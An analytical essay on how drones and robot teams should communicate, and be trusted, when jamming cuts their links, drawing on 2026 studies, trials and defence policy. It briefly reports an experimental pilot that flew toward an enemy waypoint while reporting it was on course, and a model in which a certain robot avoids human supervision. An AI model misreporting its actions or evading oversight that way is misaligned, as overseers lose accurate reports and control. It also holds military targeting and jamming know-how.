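A jammed link may still work at a much lower rate. Suppose a drone's link drops from 2 million bits per second to 2,000. A text report of 200 characters, at 8 bits each, gets through in less than a second. A compressed photograph of 400,000 bits takes more than three minutes and delays every message queued behind it.

A modest loss of bandwidth can greatly reduce video quality and operators' confidence. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), operators remotely controlled a medical robot that works inside blood vessels. When the researchers cut the bandwidth from 40 to 30 megabits per second, the median rating of video quality fell from 4 to 1 and the operators' median confidence from 6 to 3.

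The best way to economize depends on what is scarce. *Measuring the Value of One Shared Image at Robot Handoffs* (2026) points out that a limit on the number of transmissions treats a detailed image and a simple one alike, while a limit on bytes favors the simple one. A unit that is short of capacity should send smaller messages, and one that fears being located should also transmit less often. It could perhaps collect several reports and send them in one burst, but the earliest report would then be old by the time it was sent.

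The age of a report matters more when the facts change quickly. A truck moving at 15 metres per second may be 300 metres from its reported position after 20 seconds, whereas a report that a bridge has collapsed is still useful the next day. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Huang, Cooke and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US Army, includes two officers' descriptions of the digital map in their armoured vehicles. They generally avoided it in battle and used a GPS device, a paper map and the radio instead. Some icons updated slowly and others not at all, and the screen was hard to read and operate in a moving vehicle. Two officers are a very small sample, but their reaction makes sense if nothing on the screen distinguished old icons from fresh ones.

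Much shorter delays interfere with steering. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), ten people drove a robot with delays of up to half a second. Their speed and accuracy dropped significantly at 200 to 300 milliseconds. Brain recordings suggested that they began to perceive the delay at 100 to 200 milliseconds.

*CAESAR* (2026) seems to contradict this, but its longest delays were only 25 and 62 milliseconds, too short to have hindered the drivers in the other experiment. Twenty-two people carried out search-and-rescue missions in mixed reality, which overlays virtual objects on a real scene, while the researchers added delays to simulate an attack. Rescue rates were highest with the longest delays, apparently because teams responded by starting rescues earlier.

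### The send-or-stay-silent rule

A partner should send a message when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the expected loss from sending it. To apply this rule, someone has to put a number on the risk of exposure. Suppose a failed mission counts as a loss of 100 and an artillery strike on the sender's position as a loss of 4,000. If each transmission has a 1 in 500 chance of drawing a strike, the expected loss from sending it is 4,000 / 500 = 8.

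Suppose the mission will fail if the partner's picture of the situation is dangerously wrong and nobody corrects it. If there is a 5% chance that the picture is dangerously wrong, the expected loss from staying silent is 5, and the sender should stay silent. At 30%, that loss is 30, and the sender should transmit. The two options are equal at 8%.

These sums assume that the message will arrive. If it arrives with probability *d*, and *p* is the chance that the partner's picture is dangerously wrong, sending is worthwhile only when

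100 × *p* × *d* > 8.

When jamming lets only one message in five through, the expected benefit of sending falls to a fifth, but the risk of being located stays the same. At that rate, even a 30% chance of a dangerous error no longer justifies a transmission, because the expected benefit is only 100 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 6.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that can ask a user for clarification. The agent estimates how much the answer would improve its choice of action, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever the agent's confidence fell below a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes. Confidence of 85% may be enough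 to choose a flight but far too little to choose a target. The burden in these tests was the user's time and effort, which is easier to estimate than the risk that a message will draw an artillery strike.

The rule fails when the sender is wrongly certain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that, if communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty about what a person wants will always avoid that person's supervision. Certainty about facts has a similar effect. A drone that is sure of a false position because its receiver has been spoofed would calculate that it gains nothing by asking the operator to check a landmark. Designers can guard against this by requiring some messages, such as a position check before a strike, whatever the system calculates.

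The sender must also estimate what its partner is about to decide. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026) considers four ways to value a message: its effect on teammates' choices, how far it shifts shared beliefs, its size, and the age of its information. Only the first takes the receiver's decision into account. A new photograph of a truck that has not moved is large and recent but doesn't change the receiver's decision, while a few bits reporting that the truck has left may prevent a wasted flight. Age still helps set priorities, and the survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that ranks waiting commands by their age and their value to the robot's planned path.

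To predict an operator's decision, a drone's software needs information about the operator's goals and what the operator already knows. Sharing this information before take-off, when messages are easy and safe to send, can therefore reduce the number of messages needed in flight.

### How little a robot team can send

Jiang and Obst (2026), in *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams*, measured how much communication a team can do without. Their simulated robots moved around a grid completing tasks, and each went to the nearest suitable task that it believed was unfinished and unclaimed. Jiang and Obst kept this rule fixed and varied what the robots told one another. The table shows the tested scheme that used the least communication while staying reliably within five percentage points of full sharing, in which every robot broadcast everything it knew at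 every step.

| Condition | Messages sent | Success | Success with full sharing | Share of full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 robots, 12 tasks | Claims and completions | 95.4% | 97.3% | 1.1% |
| Same, but only one robot can do each task | None | 93.4% | 93.4% | 0% |
| Same as the first, but 10% of messages lost and the rest slower | About half of a stream of repeated claims, task facts and status reports | 93.7% | 96.6% | 9.9% |
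| 8 robots, 24 tasks, larger grid | Nearly all claims and completions | 96.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |

The content of the robots' messages mattered far more than the amount they shared. In an earlier round of the first condition, teams that reported only completed tasks succeeded 13% of the time. Teams that also announced which task they were starting, and when they gave one up, succeeded 97.7% of the time. News of a completed task often came after another robot had set out for it. When only one robot could do each task, messages had no value because they could not change any robot's choice.

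Repeating messages helped when some were lost. In one simulated scheme, a robot's claim to a task expired unless the robot renewed it. With 10% of messages lost, teams that kept repeating their intentions succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% for teams that did not. However, the simulation did not account for the danger of being located through transmissions, and a unit under fire might accept the lower success rate to transmit less.

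The timing of messages also mattered. When Jiang and Obst gave each of the eight robots a transmission allowance that started empty and filled gradually, average traffic was only 10 to 23% lower than in the successful scheme, but the success rate fell to between 2% and 11%. The robots probably could not announce their first claims while they were all choosing tasks. Jamming could have the same effect if it blocked a link for a few critical minutes, even if the link's average capacity seemed adequate. The simulation included no people and lost messages at random, whereas a jammer tends to block many in a row.

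### What silence means

Saving messages makes silence more common, and its meaning depends on the link. Suppose that a drone has a problem in 20% of ten-minute periods and always reports it, but otherwise sends nothing. If the link never fails, silence means that all is well. If it fails 30% of the time, the chance that silence hides a problem is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.86 = 7%.

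If the link fails 90% of the time, the chance is 0.18 / 0.98 = 18%, barely below the original 20%, so the operator learns almost nothing from silence.

The calculation assumes that the link fails equally often with and without a problem. An enemy who jams the radio while attacking the drone breaks that assumption. If the link fails 80% of the time when there is a problem and 17.5% of the time when there is none, it still fails 30% of the time overall. But the chance that a silent drone has a problem rises to 0.16 / 0.96 = 17%. An operator who knew only the link's average failure rate would estimate it at 7%.

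One remedy is a scheduled check-in, in which the drone sends "all well" in every period without a problem. Here is the effect over 100 periods when the link fails 30% of the time, whether or not the drone has a problem.

| | Drone reports only problems | Drone also checks in |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 20 | 100 |
| Silent periods | 86 | 30 |
| Problems hidden by silence | 6 | 6 |
| Chance that a silent period hides a problem | 7% | 20% |

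Check-ins show the operator which periods to worry about, but they don't get any more problem reports through. With them, an operator who sent someone to investigate every silence would find the same six problems in 30 trips instead of 86. They also require five times as many transmissions, each of which an enemy could use to locate the drone. A fixed timetable lets the enemy know when to listen, although the operator and drone can use an irregular one set in advance. However, steady traffic conceals whether anything unusual is happening.

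Soldiers can agree in advance on what silence will mean. Huang and colleagues list GOTWA, a five-point plan that a leader gives before leaving the group: where I am going, which others I am taking, the time of my return, what to do if I don't return, and what actions to take if either party is hit. The group expects silence until the return time, and if it continues after that, everyone already knows what to do. An operator could set a drone's return time in the same way, but that time would be wrong if the mission changed and nobody could send a new one.

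The machine also needs a rule for what to do when the operator does not reply. Suppose a supply vehicle requests permission to cross a damaged bridge. If its software treats silence as consent, an enemy can send it across by jamming the reply. If silence means "wait", the enemy can hold it in place the same way. Operators have to decide beforehand which of these mistakes they would rather risk.

### Time stamps and short codes

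A time stamp shows the receiver how old a report is, and marking the second of the day takes only 17 bits. If the truck's last report is 20 seconds old, the operator's screen can show its position as a circle 300 metres in radius instead of a dot, and widen the circle until a new report arrives. The sender's and receiver's clocks have to agree, but many systems set their clocks by satellite, so spoofed satellite signals could make an old report look new.

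Short codes agreed in advance save much more capacity than a time stamp uses. Eight bits can distinguish 256 prepared messages, such as "battery rule blocked detour". With a time stamp and a 32-bit authentication code, the message is 57 bits long. A 200-character report with the same additions is 1,649 bits long, so it keeps the transmitter on the air about 29 times as long, not counting the radio's own overhead. The digital map that Huang and colleagues describe already let soldiers send preformatted reports of enemy activity or supplies.

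Codes can convey only what someone anticipated. If the truck turns out to be marked as an ambulance and the list has no code for that, the drone must either send a longer message or use the closest code and mislead the operator. People also have to learn the codes, and both sides need the same edition of the list. A drone using last week's list could send a valid, authenticated message that the operator's screen translates wrongly.

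### The Arizona State experiments

Training can also teach people what to send and when. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied 30 teams of three that flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft to photograph targets. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, who communicated by text chat. The navigator and photographer were participants. The experimenters told them that the pilot was a computer program with limited language skills, but it was a person in another room following a script.

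The researchers gave each of three groups of ten teams a different kind of training:

- Control training covered the basic tasks and roles.
- Coordination training added a pilot that set an example in one practice mission. It sent information early, and it asked for anything missing after 20 seconds instead of 60.
- Trust-calibration training warned participants that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During practice the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted them to send the message again.

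Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. From the second mission on, the researchers introduced failures. Some were equipment failures, such as a seven-minute cut that kept the photographer's messages from reaching the pilot. Others were failures of the pilot itself, which, for example, misinterpreted messages or headed for an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course.

| Outcome | Coordination training, compared with control | Trust-calibration training, compared with control |
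|---|---|---|
| Information sent per request | Higher | No significant difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Higher | No significant difference |
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | More often | No improvement |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No improvement | No improvement |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher |
| Longer trust questionnaire | No significant difference | No significant difference |

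The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and trust calibration to help with the pilot's failures. They suggest that equipment failures required improvisation, such as sending the photographer's messages through the navigator, but the training had covered only the routine exchange. As for trust, only the pilot could fly the aircraft, so participants who recognized its mistakes still had to rely on it.

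It is also unclear whether the trust-calibration group's trust was better calibrated. Its teams kept their trust through failures that lowered trust in the control group, but the study did not compare either group's trust with the pilot's actual reliability.

The benefit of coordination training might not carry over fully to a contested environment, because sending a chat message carried no penalty and revealed nobody's position. An unrequested message takes one transmission, while a request and its answer take two, so sending information before anyone asks saves transmissions only if the partner would otherwise have asked more than half the time. The photographer also saw an error message whenever the link to the pilot was down, so these teams never had to work out whether silence meant a broken link. A person played the pilot, so the results show how people respond to a machine that communicates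 well, but not whether engineers can build one.

*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, looks more closely at information that people sent before anyone asked for it. The data appear to come from the same 30 teams, so this is not an independent test. People generally sent more unrequested information in the missions with failures than in the first mission, which had none. The navigator sent the most, mainly to the pilot, who needed it to fly.

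In the missions with failures, people trusted the supposed AI less than their human teammate. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that sending unrequested information was associated with rising trust between the humans but not with trust in the AI. Their results are not entirely consistent, since they also report that the navigator trusted the photographer more in the trouble-free mission.

The pilot's script never let it volunteer information, which might have made it seem a poor teammate. But it also misunderstood messages and flew towards the enemy, and those mistakes alone could have made people trust it less. The missions with failures always came last, so practice may explain some of the extra sharing. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from the study whether sharing builds trust or trust encourages sharing. A fairer test would compare a pilot that volunteers information with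 one that doesn't, with both making the same mistakes.

In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to give immediate help. Trust dropped by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but recovered better over time when the robot gave one. If the same is true in combat, a short code for "busy, will come later" might be worth sending on a long mission but not on a five-minute one.

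*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) compared a robot that was more responsive to people with one that was less responsive. When communication broke down often, the more responsive robot lost its advantage on one measure of trust. With only 29 participants, the effect on the other measure, perceived reliability, was too uncertain to interpret.

### Crews with robotic combat vehicles

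Soldiers' trust in a machine also affects how much they have to communicate with it. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Soldiers in one armoured vehicle controlled armed robotic vehicles. Each robotic vehicle had an operator and a gunner, and four such crews took part in live firing.

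The crews reached the qualifying score of 70 out of 100 in 23 of 28 engagements. Most of the failures came from the least experienced crew, which was slow to find and hit targets. Yet the operators rated the robotic vehicles' trustworthiness at only 1.6 out of 7 on average, and the gunners rated it at 3.5. The soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the automated functions, even after substantial training. They worried about safety and reliability, and the vehicles' speed was limited in autonomous mode. Brewer and colleagues suggest that a lack of transparency when systems failed may also have reduced trust.

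The gunners rated the vehicles' autonomous driving poorly although they had not used it, perhaps because they had picked up the operators' opinion. Opinions of a machine can apparently spread among crew members without any message from the machine.

The researchers also analysed transcripts of four firing runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up about 6 to 8% of the crews' speech, compared with 2.7% in ordinary language. In the run with the lowest score, the figure was about 4%. Good crews may tell each other more about what they see, but four transcripts are too few to establish that, and a crew that finds fewer targets also has less to talk about.

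The crews succeeded despite their low trust because they could take over manually, but Brewer and colleagues report no jamming during these exercises. Driving a vehicle remotely requires a continuous stream of video from the vehicle and commands to it, whereas a vehicle that drives itself needs only occasional orders. Crews that distrust the autonomous mode therefore depend most on the radio and would lose the most if an enemy jammed it. Still, the soldiers' low trust ratings may have been accurate for a machine so early in its development.

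## Trusting a system that is out of contact

Jamming can put even a self-driving vehicle out of contact, meaning that it can neither report to its operator nor receive orders. Its software may still calculate its position, the reasons for its actions and its chances of success, but it cannot send this information to anyone.

Loss of contact raises the most serious objection to the claim that only transparency can justify trust. An operator who sends a drone into heavy jamming has to decide before take-off whether to rely on it while it is out of contact. If that decision can ever be a good one, its grounds can't come from anything the operator and drone show each other later, and the claim is false. Possible grounds are tested performance in similar conditions, limits on what the drone may do, an agreed response to losing the link, and a record that people read afterwards.

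### Tests in similar conditions

Suppose an aircraft has flown 200 test missions, 180 with clear signals and 20 under jamming. It succeeded on 171 of the clear flights (95%) and 12 of the jammed ones (60%), for an overall success rate of 91.5%. The 60% rate, not the overall one, is relevant to an operator who has just lost contact, because whatever cut the link has probably disturbed the aircraft's navigation too. With only 20 jammed flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

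The test also has to use the hardware that will fly. The best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. A result from the laboratory version would therefore overstate the drone's performance.

Simulations can miss ordinary events. CSET gives the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software had recognized pedestrians very accurately in simulations, but it dealt poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as by crossing away from a junction or walking beside a bicycle.

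Some systems also change after they are tested. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems lets devices train their AI locally and share the updates so that they adapt quickly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. If a drone passes its tests on Monday and learns to recognize a new kind of truck on Tuesday, those tests did not cover its updated AI. Engineers could freeze the software before each mission or repeat the tests after every update, but either would slow the adaptation.

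An autonomous system's performance can fall by an unknown amount in conditions that no test covered, and nobody is in contact to notice. Jules Hurst, in a collection from the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that a human driver who hit a pedestrian would stop at once, whereas a self-driving car might keep going. The software lacks the wider understanding needed to recognize that something has gone wrong.

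The usual remedy is harsher testing. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), an Atlantic Council report, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none, and to test AI in battlefield conditions that were not part of its training. Such tests would show how badly a system fails in some unfamiliar conditions, but they can't measure how it would perform in conditions that nobody thought of, which an enemy has strong reason to look for.

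The Atlantic Council acknowledges support for the report from Leidos, Primer AI, Latent AI and Edge Case, companies that may gain from wider military use of AI. Under its rules, the council keeps control of the content. Still, Daniels hopes training will replace "reflexive doubt" with earned confidence, and does not consider that the doubt may be justified, as it may have been among the crews at Fort Carson.

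### Limits on area, time, target and action

Limits work differently from tests. They don't make the machine more accurate, but they reduce what its mistakes can do.

| Limit | Example | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Only the road between the bridge and the farm | The machine's estimate of its position | A spoofed position puts the drone outside the area while its software registers it as inside |
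| Time | Break off five minutes after losing contact | A clock on board | The situation changes sooner than planners expected |
| Target | Only the truck that the operator marked | Recognition software | A similar truck drives past, or civilians board the right one |
| Action | Photograph but do not strike | A missing or locked weapon | The photographs arrive too late to be useful |

Suppose a drone's software mistakes a civilian lorry for its target once in every 200 encounters. In an area with four lorries, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995⁴ = 2%. In an area with a hundred, it is 39%. An operator who can't improve the software, or even understand it, can therefore still make the mission much safer by drawing a smaller area.

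Planners can work out a time limit in a similar way. Suppose destroying the truck is worth 1, hitting a friendly patrol is worth −20, and each minute of silence brings a 1% chance that the patrol reaches the road. After *t* minutes, the chance that the patrol is there is *p* = 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Carrying on is worthwhile only while 1 − *p* > 20*p*. This holds while *p* is below 4.8%, a level it passes just before five minutes have passed. If the patrol is three times as likely to arrive in any minute, the limit should be just over a minute and a half.

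That sum also shows the weakness of all limits set in advance, which is that people can base them only on what they know at the time. A drone that obeys its five-minute limit will still strike the patrol if the patrol arrives in the second minute.

Under Hurst's rule, identification software may run unsupervised only if the probable harm from a mistake is small compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can reduce the risk through control measures. A scouting flight easily meets this test. A strike on a vehicle cannot be reversed, so whether it meets the test depends entirely on the control measures.

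Limits on action can also ensure that people choose what to attack. The Norwegian army has received a drone swarm that works this way, according to *The Army has received its first swarm drones* by FFI, the defence research institute that worked on the swarm. An operator might ask the swarm to find every enemy target in an area. The operator then decides what should happen, and the software works out how. If jamming cuts off the swarm, the operator won't receive its findings until it is back in range, but a mistaken finding will not lead to a strike in the meantime.

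### What the machine does when the link fails

A machine that loses contact can carry on, turn back, circle, land or wait. None of these is safe everywhere. A supply vehicle can usually stop, but a circling aircraft burns fuel, and one that flies home may lead the enemy to its operator. Settling the behaviour beforehand makes it useful, because an operator who knows that a drone will turn back can clear its return route and tell nearby air defences to expect it.

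The operator and the drone also need the same rule for when contact counts as lost. A drone that waits two seconds will abandon missions over brief dropouts, while waiting a minute at 20 metres per second means flying another 1.2 kilometres before changing course. If jamming blocks the operator's commands in one direction but not the video feed in the other, the operator will see the drone leave its route without an order. An operator who didn't know the rule might mistake that for a fault or a hijacking.

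CSET gives a related example from convoys in which soldiers drive the lead truck and uncrewed trucks follow. A soldier needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle, so designers have to build in a way to ask it what-if questions. An operator at base could likewise ask what the drone will do if it loses satellite navigation past the river. The drone would then provide information about its behavior before the mission instead of during it.

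An enemy can also learn the agreed behaviour, as did the Ukrainian jammer crew that made returning drones circle until they ran out of fuel. Armies can change the behaviour between missions, as long as every operator has the current version. A drone that chose its behaviour at random would be harder to exploit, but its own side couldn't predict it either.

### Records read afterwards

In a test of record-keeping with the Swedish Air Force, Scaleout ran its software on two ground computers, one with a stable link and one whose link it degraded and then cut. According to the company's account, reported by Tom's Hardware, the isolated computer kept analysing images at full speed and stored its detections. When the link returned, it sent its data in order of priority, starting with a signal that it was still working, followed by critical alerts.

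A record like this can support trust in the next mission by showing whether the machine stayed within its limits, though it comes too late to help with the mission it describes. It also helps investigators establish who set those limits, and the prospect of an inquiry may make commanders more careful when they set them.

The drones that return may make the whole group look more reliable than it was, though. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones that lose contact, 60 return, and the records show that 57 of those, or 95%, behaved correctly. If 20 of the 40 missing drones were shot down while working properly and the other 20 malfunctioned, the real figure is 77%. A drone that explodes on its target leaves no record unless it sent one first. And if an enemy spoofed a drone's navigation, the record will contain the false positions, so an analyst may conclude that the drone flew its planned route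 when it went somewhere else.

Daniels recommends quicker feedback between industry and the people who use these systems, and draws on the experience of John Deere and Tesla in earning users' trust. This feedback is easier to collect from a tractor than from a combat system, which may not be recovered and whose failures may have been caused by an enemy.

### Systems in use and on trial in 2026

In Ukraine, machines have to continue without their operators more often than anywhere else. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of uncrewed systems a year, according to Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who interviewed people with experience in Ukraine. Many of the small drones carry some AI, but the pilot's skill still limits how well most of them perform.

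In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a round-up of expert opinion by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, one expert explains how a drone can continue after jamming. The operator guides it to the target area. If contact then fails, the drone searches for the target and identifies it without help. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, says the software compares the camera's images with stored examples and steers towards a match, but does not understand the situation as an operator would. People still choose what the drone looks for and load the examples.

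Irina Terekh, who runs the drone and missile maker Fire Point, tells UNN that her company corrects the final approach by comparing camera images with a map, but that a human should make the final decision. If the link is lost by then, the human can only have made that decision earlier. Terekh is describing her own company's policy, and the round-up gives no success rates for any of these drones.

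A drone with AI can still go wrong while carrying out its program, so the round-up is too generous when it suggests that electronic warfare can't, in a sense, confuse such a drone. Another passage in the round-up warns that a system error in a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. A compass error of two degrees would put the drone 7 kilometres to one side by the end of that flight, and whether a comparison with the map could correct the error depends on visibility and on the map.

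Evidence from peacetime trials comes mainly from the companies that ran them. L3Harris (2026), an American defence company, announced on 16 July that it and the software firm Shield AI had completed a flight test in which uncrewed aircraft detected, analysed and responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention. Shield AI's software, aboard an electronic warfare drone called Green Wolf, used the threat data to route follow-on aircraft through a safe zone. Unmanned Airspace's *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first DiSCO flight test* gives the same account and attributes it to the companies.

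The flight followed a February simulation with real hardware, which Taylor (2026) describes in *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI*, again from a company statement. Several drones supplied data for a shared picture of the threats, and another aircraft relayed communications. The system therefore works without a person but still needs radio. A jammer that cut the aircraft off from one another would remove the data the rerouting depends on.

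The Swedish test widely reported in September went further because it involved a weapon. Scaleout's software flew a low-cost munition from BAE Systems Bofors, located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware, citing Ars Technica and the company's video, reports that the reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320, which left little time for the situation to change.

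The drone chose which vehicle to strike, but people had set its parameters, which told it to engage an armoured engineering vehicle. Headlines said that it had picked its own target, though the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that it relied on a human-drawn map. Scaleout says the mission needed no communication and offers this as evidence that the drone can resist electronic warfare. But a pilot stood by as a failsafe, which would be pointless without some way to reach the drone. Finishing a mission without using a link is also easier than finishing it while an enemy jams both the link and satellite navigation. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since even a drone that fails half its missions has a 50% chance of passing a single test.

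| System | Who reports it | What the machine did alone | State of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones | Makers, analysts and a former officer | Continued to a chosen target, or searched an area for one | Cut by enemy jamming |
| L3Harris and Shield AI | The companies | Detected threats and rerouted other aircraft | Aircraft shared data with one another |
| Swedish munition | The software's maker, through the press | Found, ranked and struck a vehicle | Not needed, but a pilot stood by |
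| Swedish ground computer | The software's maker, through the press | Analysed images and stored detections | Deliberately cut |

Only the first row comes from combat, and it has no published failure rate. The clearest test of losing contact was done in a laboratory, on a computer that carried no weapon. According to Tom's Hardware, NATO is supporting Scaleout with 100,000 euros and access to training and test sites, but there has been no official order or use in combat yet.

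### What soldiers would trust

It is hard to establish whether soldiers would rely on such machines. CSET found in 2021 that few American military research programmes on autonomy or AI directly studied trust between people and machines. Most programmes tried to build qualities such as reliability and explainability into the machine and expected trust to follow.

Public surveys have large samples but don't directly measure soldiers' trust in military systems. CSET cites a survey of 18,000 adults aged 16 to 64 in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. Younger people trusted it more than older ones. If this difference is due to age rather than generation, junior soldiers may always be more willing to rely on a machine than the commanders who decide whether to send it. But CSET also mentions earlier research on attitudes to robots in which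 American participants were the most positive. The results evidently depend on the question, and respondents asked about "AI" may be thinking of a chatbot.

The low ratings from Fort Carson concern real weapons, but they come from very few people. Some of them rated a driving mode they had never used, so their opinions may have had little basis, even if firmly held.

Even a large survey of officers with combat experience would record their attitudes toward a system rather than whether they would rely on it. An officer may sincerely say that she would never let a drone strike while out of contact, then allow it when her unit is about to be overrun. Another may approve of the idea in a classroom but refuse when his own patrol is nearby. Answers also depend on whether the question mentions a time limit, a marked target or a test record, all of which matter to a sensible decision. A survey also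 can't show whether the system would deserve the trust.

Ramos (2026) begins his case for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People* with his Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Personal testimony like this conveys what a decision under fire involves, but one platoon's experience can't show how often human judgment prevents or causes mistakes.

Flight tests could come closer to showing how people behave. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made pilots' trust part of its Air Combat Evolution programme, in which software flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights. But safety pilots sat in the cockpit, where they could watch the software and take back the controls, so measurements of their trust would be little guide to how far operators would trust a drone that jamming has cut off from contact.

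### An unsupervised machine or a broken link

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argued in a 2026 paper that lost communications are the strongest reason to use autonomous systems and also the clearest reason to fear them. A drone that can act alone can continue its mission after losing contact, when other drones would be useless. But no one can recall it then, and jamming, deception and unfamiliar surroundings make its software most likely to fail in these conditions. Older systems such as Patriot followed written rules that engineers could trace after an accident, but software that learns from examples can give wrong answers with high confidence and no warning sign.

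Experience with civilian cars supports that worry. Waymo's driverless taxis carry far bulkier sensors than a small drone and keep to roads the company has validated, yet Steckler notes that they still need guidance from remote staff in difficult situations. A drone out of contact can't get that help, and it operates where people are trying to deceive it.

ARI also doubts that supervision works well even when the link is up, because people defer to the machine, have too little time and end up approving whatever it proposes. If that is right, losing contact removes less protection than it seems to, but this does not make unsupervised machines safer.

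One argument for bounded autonomy is that a machine's behaviour is easier to predict when it follows a simple rule than when it depends on a pilot's late or missing commands. Suppose a pilot loses contact with a small drone 400 metres from a marked truck. Without guidance, the drone might veer by 15 degrees and come down more than 100 metres from the truck. With a target lock, it flies to the truck, and if the software loses the truck, it can dive into an empty field that the operator chose beforehand. A half-working link may be worse than none, because a pilot steering by video that is two seconds old sees the drone 40 metres behind its true position.

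Sending machines instead of people may also save lives. CSET cites an estimate by RAND researchers that a convoy with soldiers in the lead truck and uncrewed trucks behind would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk than current practice does.

However predictably a drone flies, a patrol may arrive on the road while it is out of contact. At 20 metres per second, the last 400 metres take 20 seconds. If the chance of a patrol arriving is 1% per minute, it is about 0.3% over those 20 seconds and 45% over an hour's search. A drone that searches for an hour also has to choose among many vehicles, each of which its software may misidentify, while a drone already locked onto a target only has to track that one. Predictability is therefore a strong argument for letting a drone finish a task that a person has just chosen, but the argument weakens the longer the drone is out of contact and the more choices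 it has to make. ARI's objection applies mostly to long searches, while the best examples its opponents give involve short flights.

### Rules on human judgment

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it provides for weapons that select and engage targets with no further intervention. A commander can therefore exercise that judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the place and the time. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) states that those who authorize or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

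The directive has treated lost contact as a danger since its first version. That version, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted in 2012, listed degraded communications among the causes of failures that could lead a weapon to engage a target its users did not intend.

The rule may be changing. In June 2026 the president ordered an update, which was due in early September, and CSIS notes that he also ordered yearly reviews after that. Those reviews would allow the rule to be revised as the technology changes, but operators and testers would have to adapt to any revisions.

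In a letter to the defence secretary on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any update that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over force. For systems out of contact, losing testing would matter at least as much as losing supervision, because the test record is one of the few things an operator can still rely on. Steckler similarly wants the Pentagon to modernize its testing and oversight rather than gut them, partly because soldiers won't use machines they have no reason to trust.

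NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive also lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill (Coons and Reed, 2026), would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and also make it policy to maximize autonomy. By July, a Senate panel had approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

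ARI wants Congress to go further and guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and defensive systems that have to react immediately would be exempt. But an operator who is out of contact with a weapon can't use the five seconds, so the law would either forbid the strike or let a commander waive the requirement before launch. With a waiver, the decision would be made before launch, which the present directive already allows. ARI's other proposal may help more. It would require makers to document each system's tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses before they could win a contract, and an operator could consult that document before sending a drone where it will lose contact.

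Military doctrine is moving towards less direct control. In April the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets, but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the document describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. According to the report, the document also states that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing present practice, so the statement doesn't contradict the passage on full autonomy, which concerns the future.

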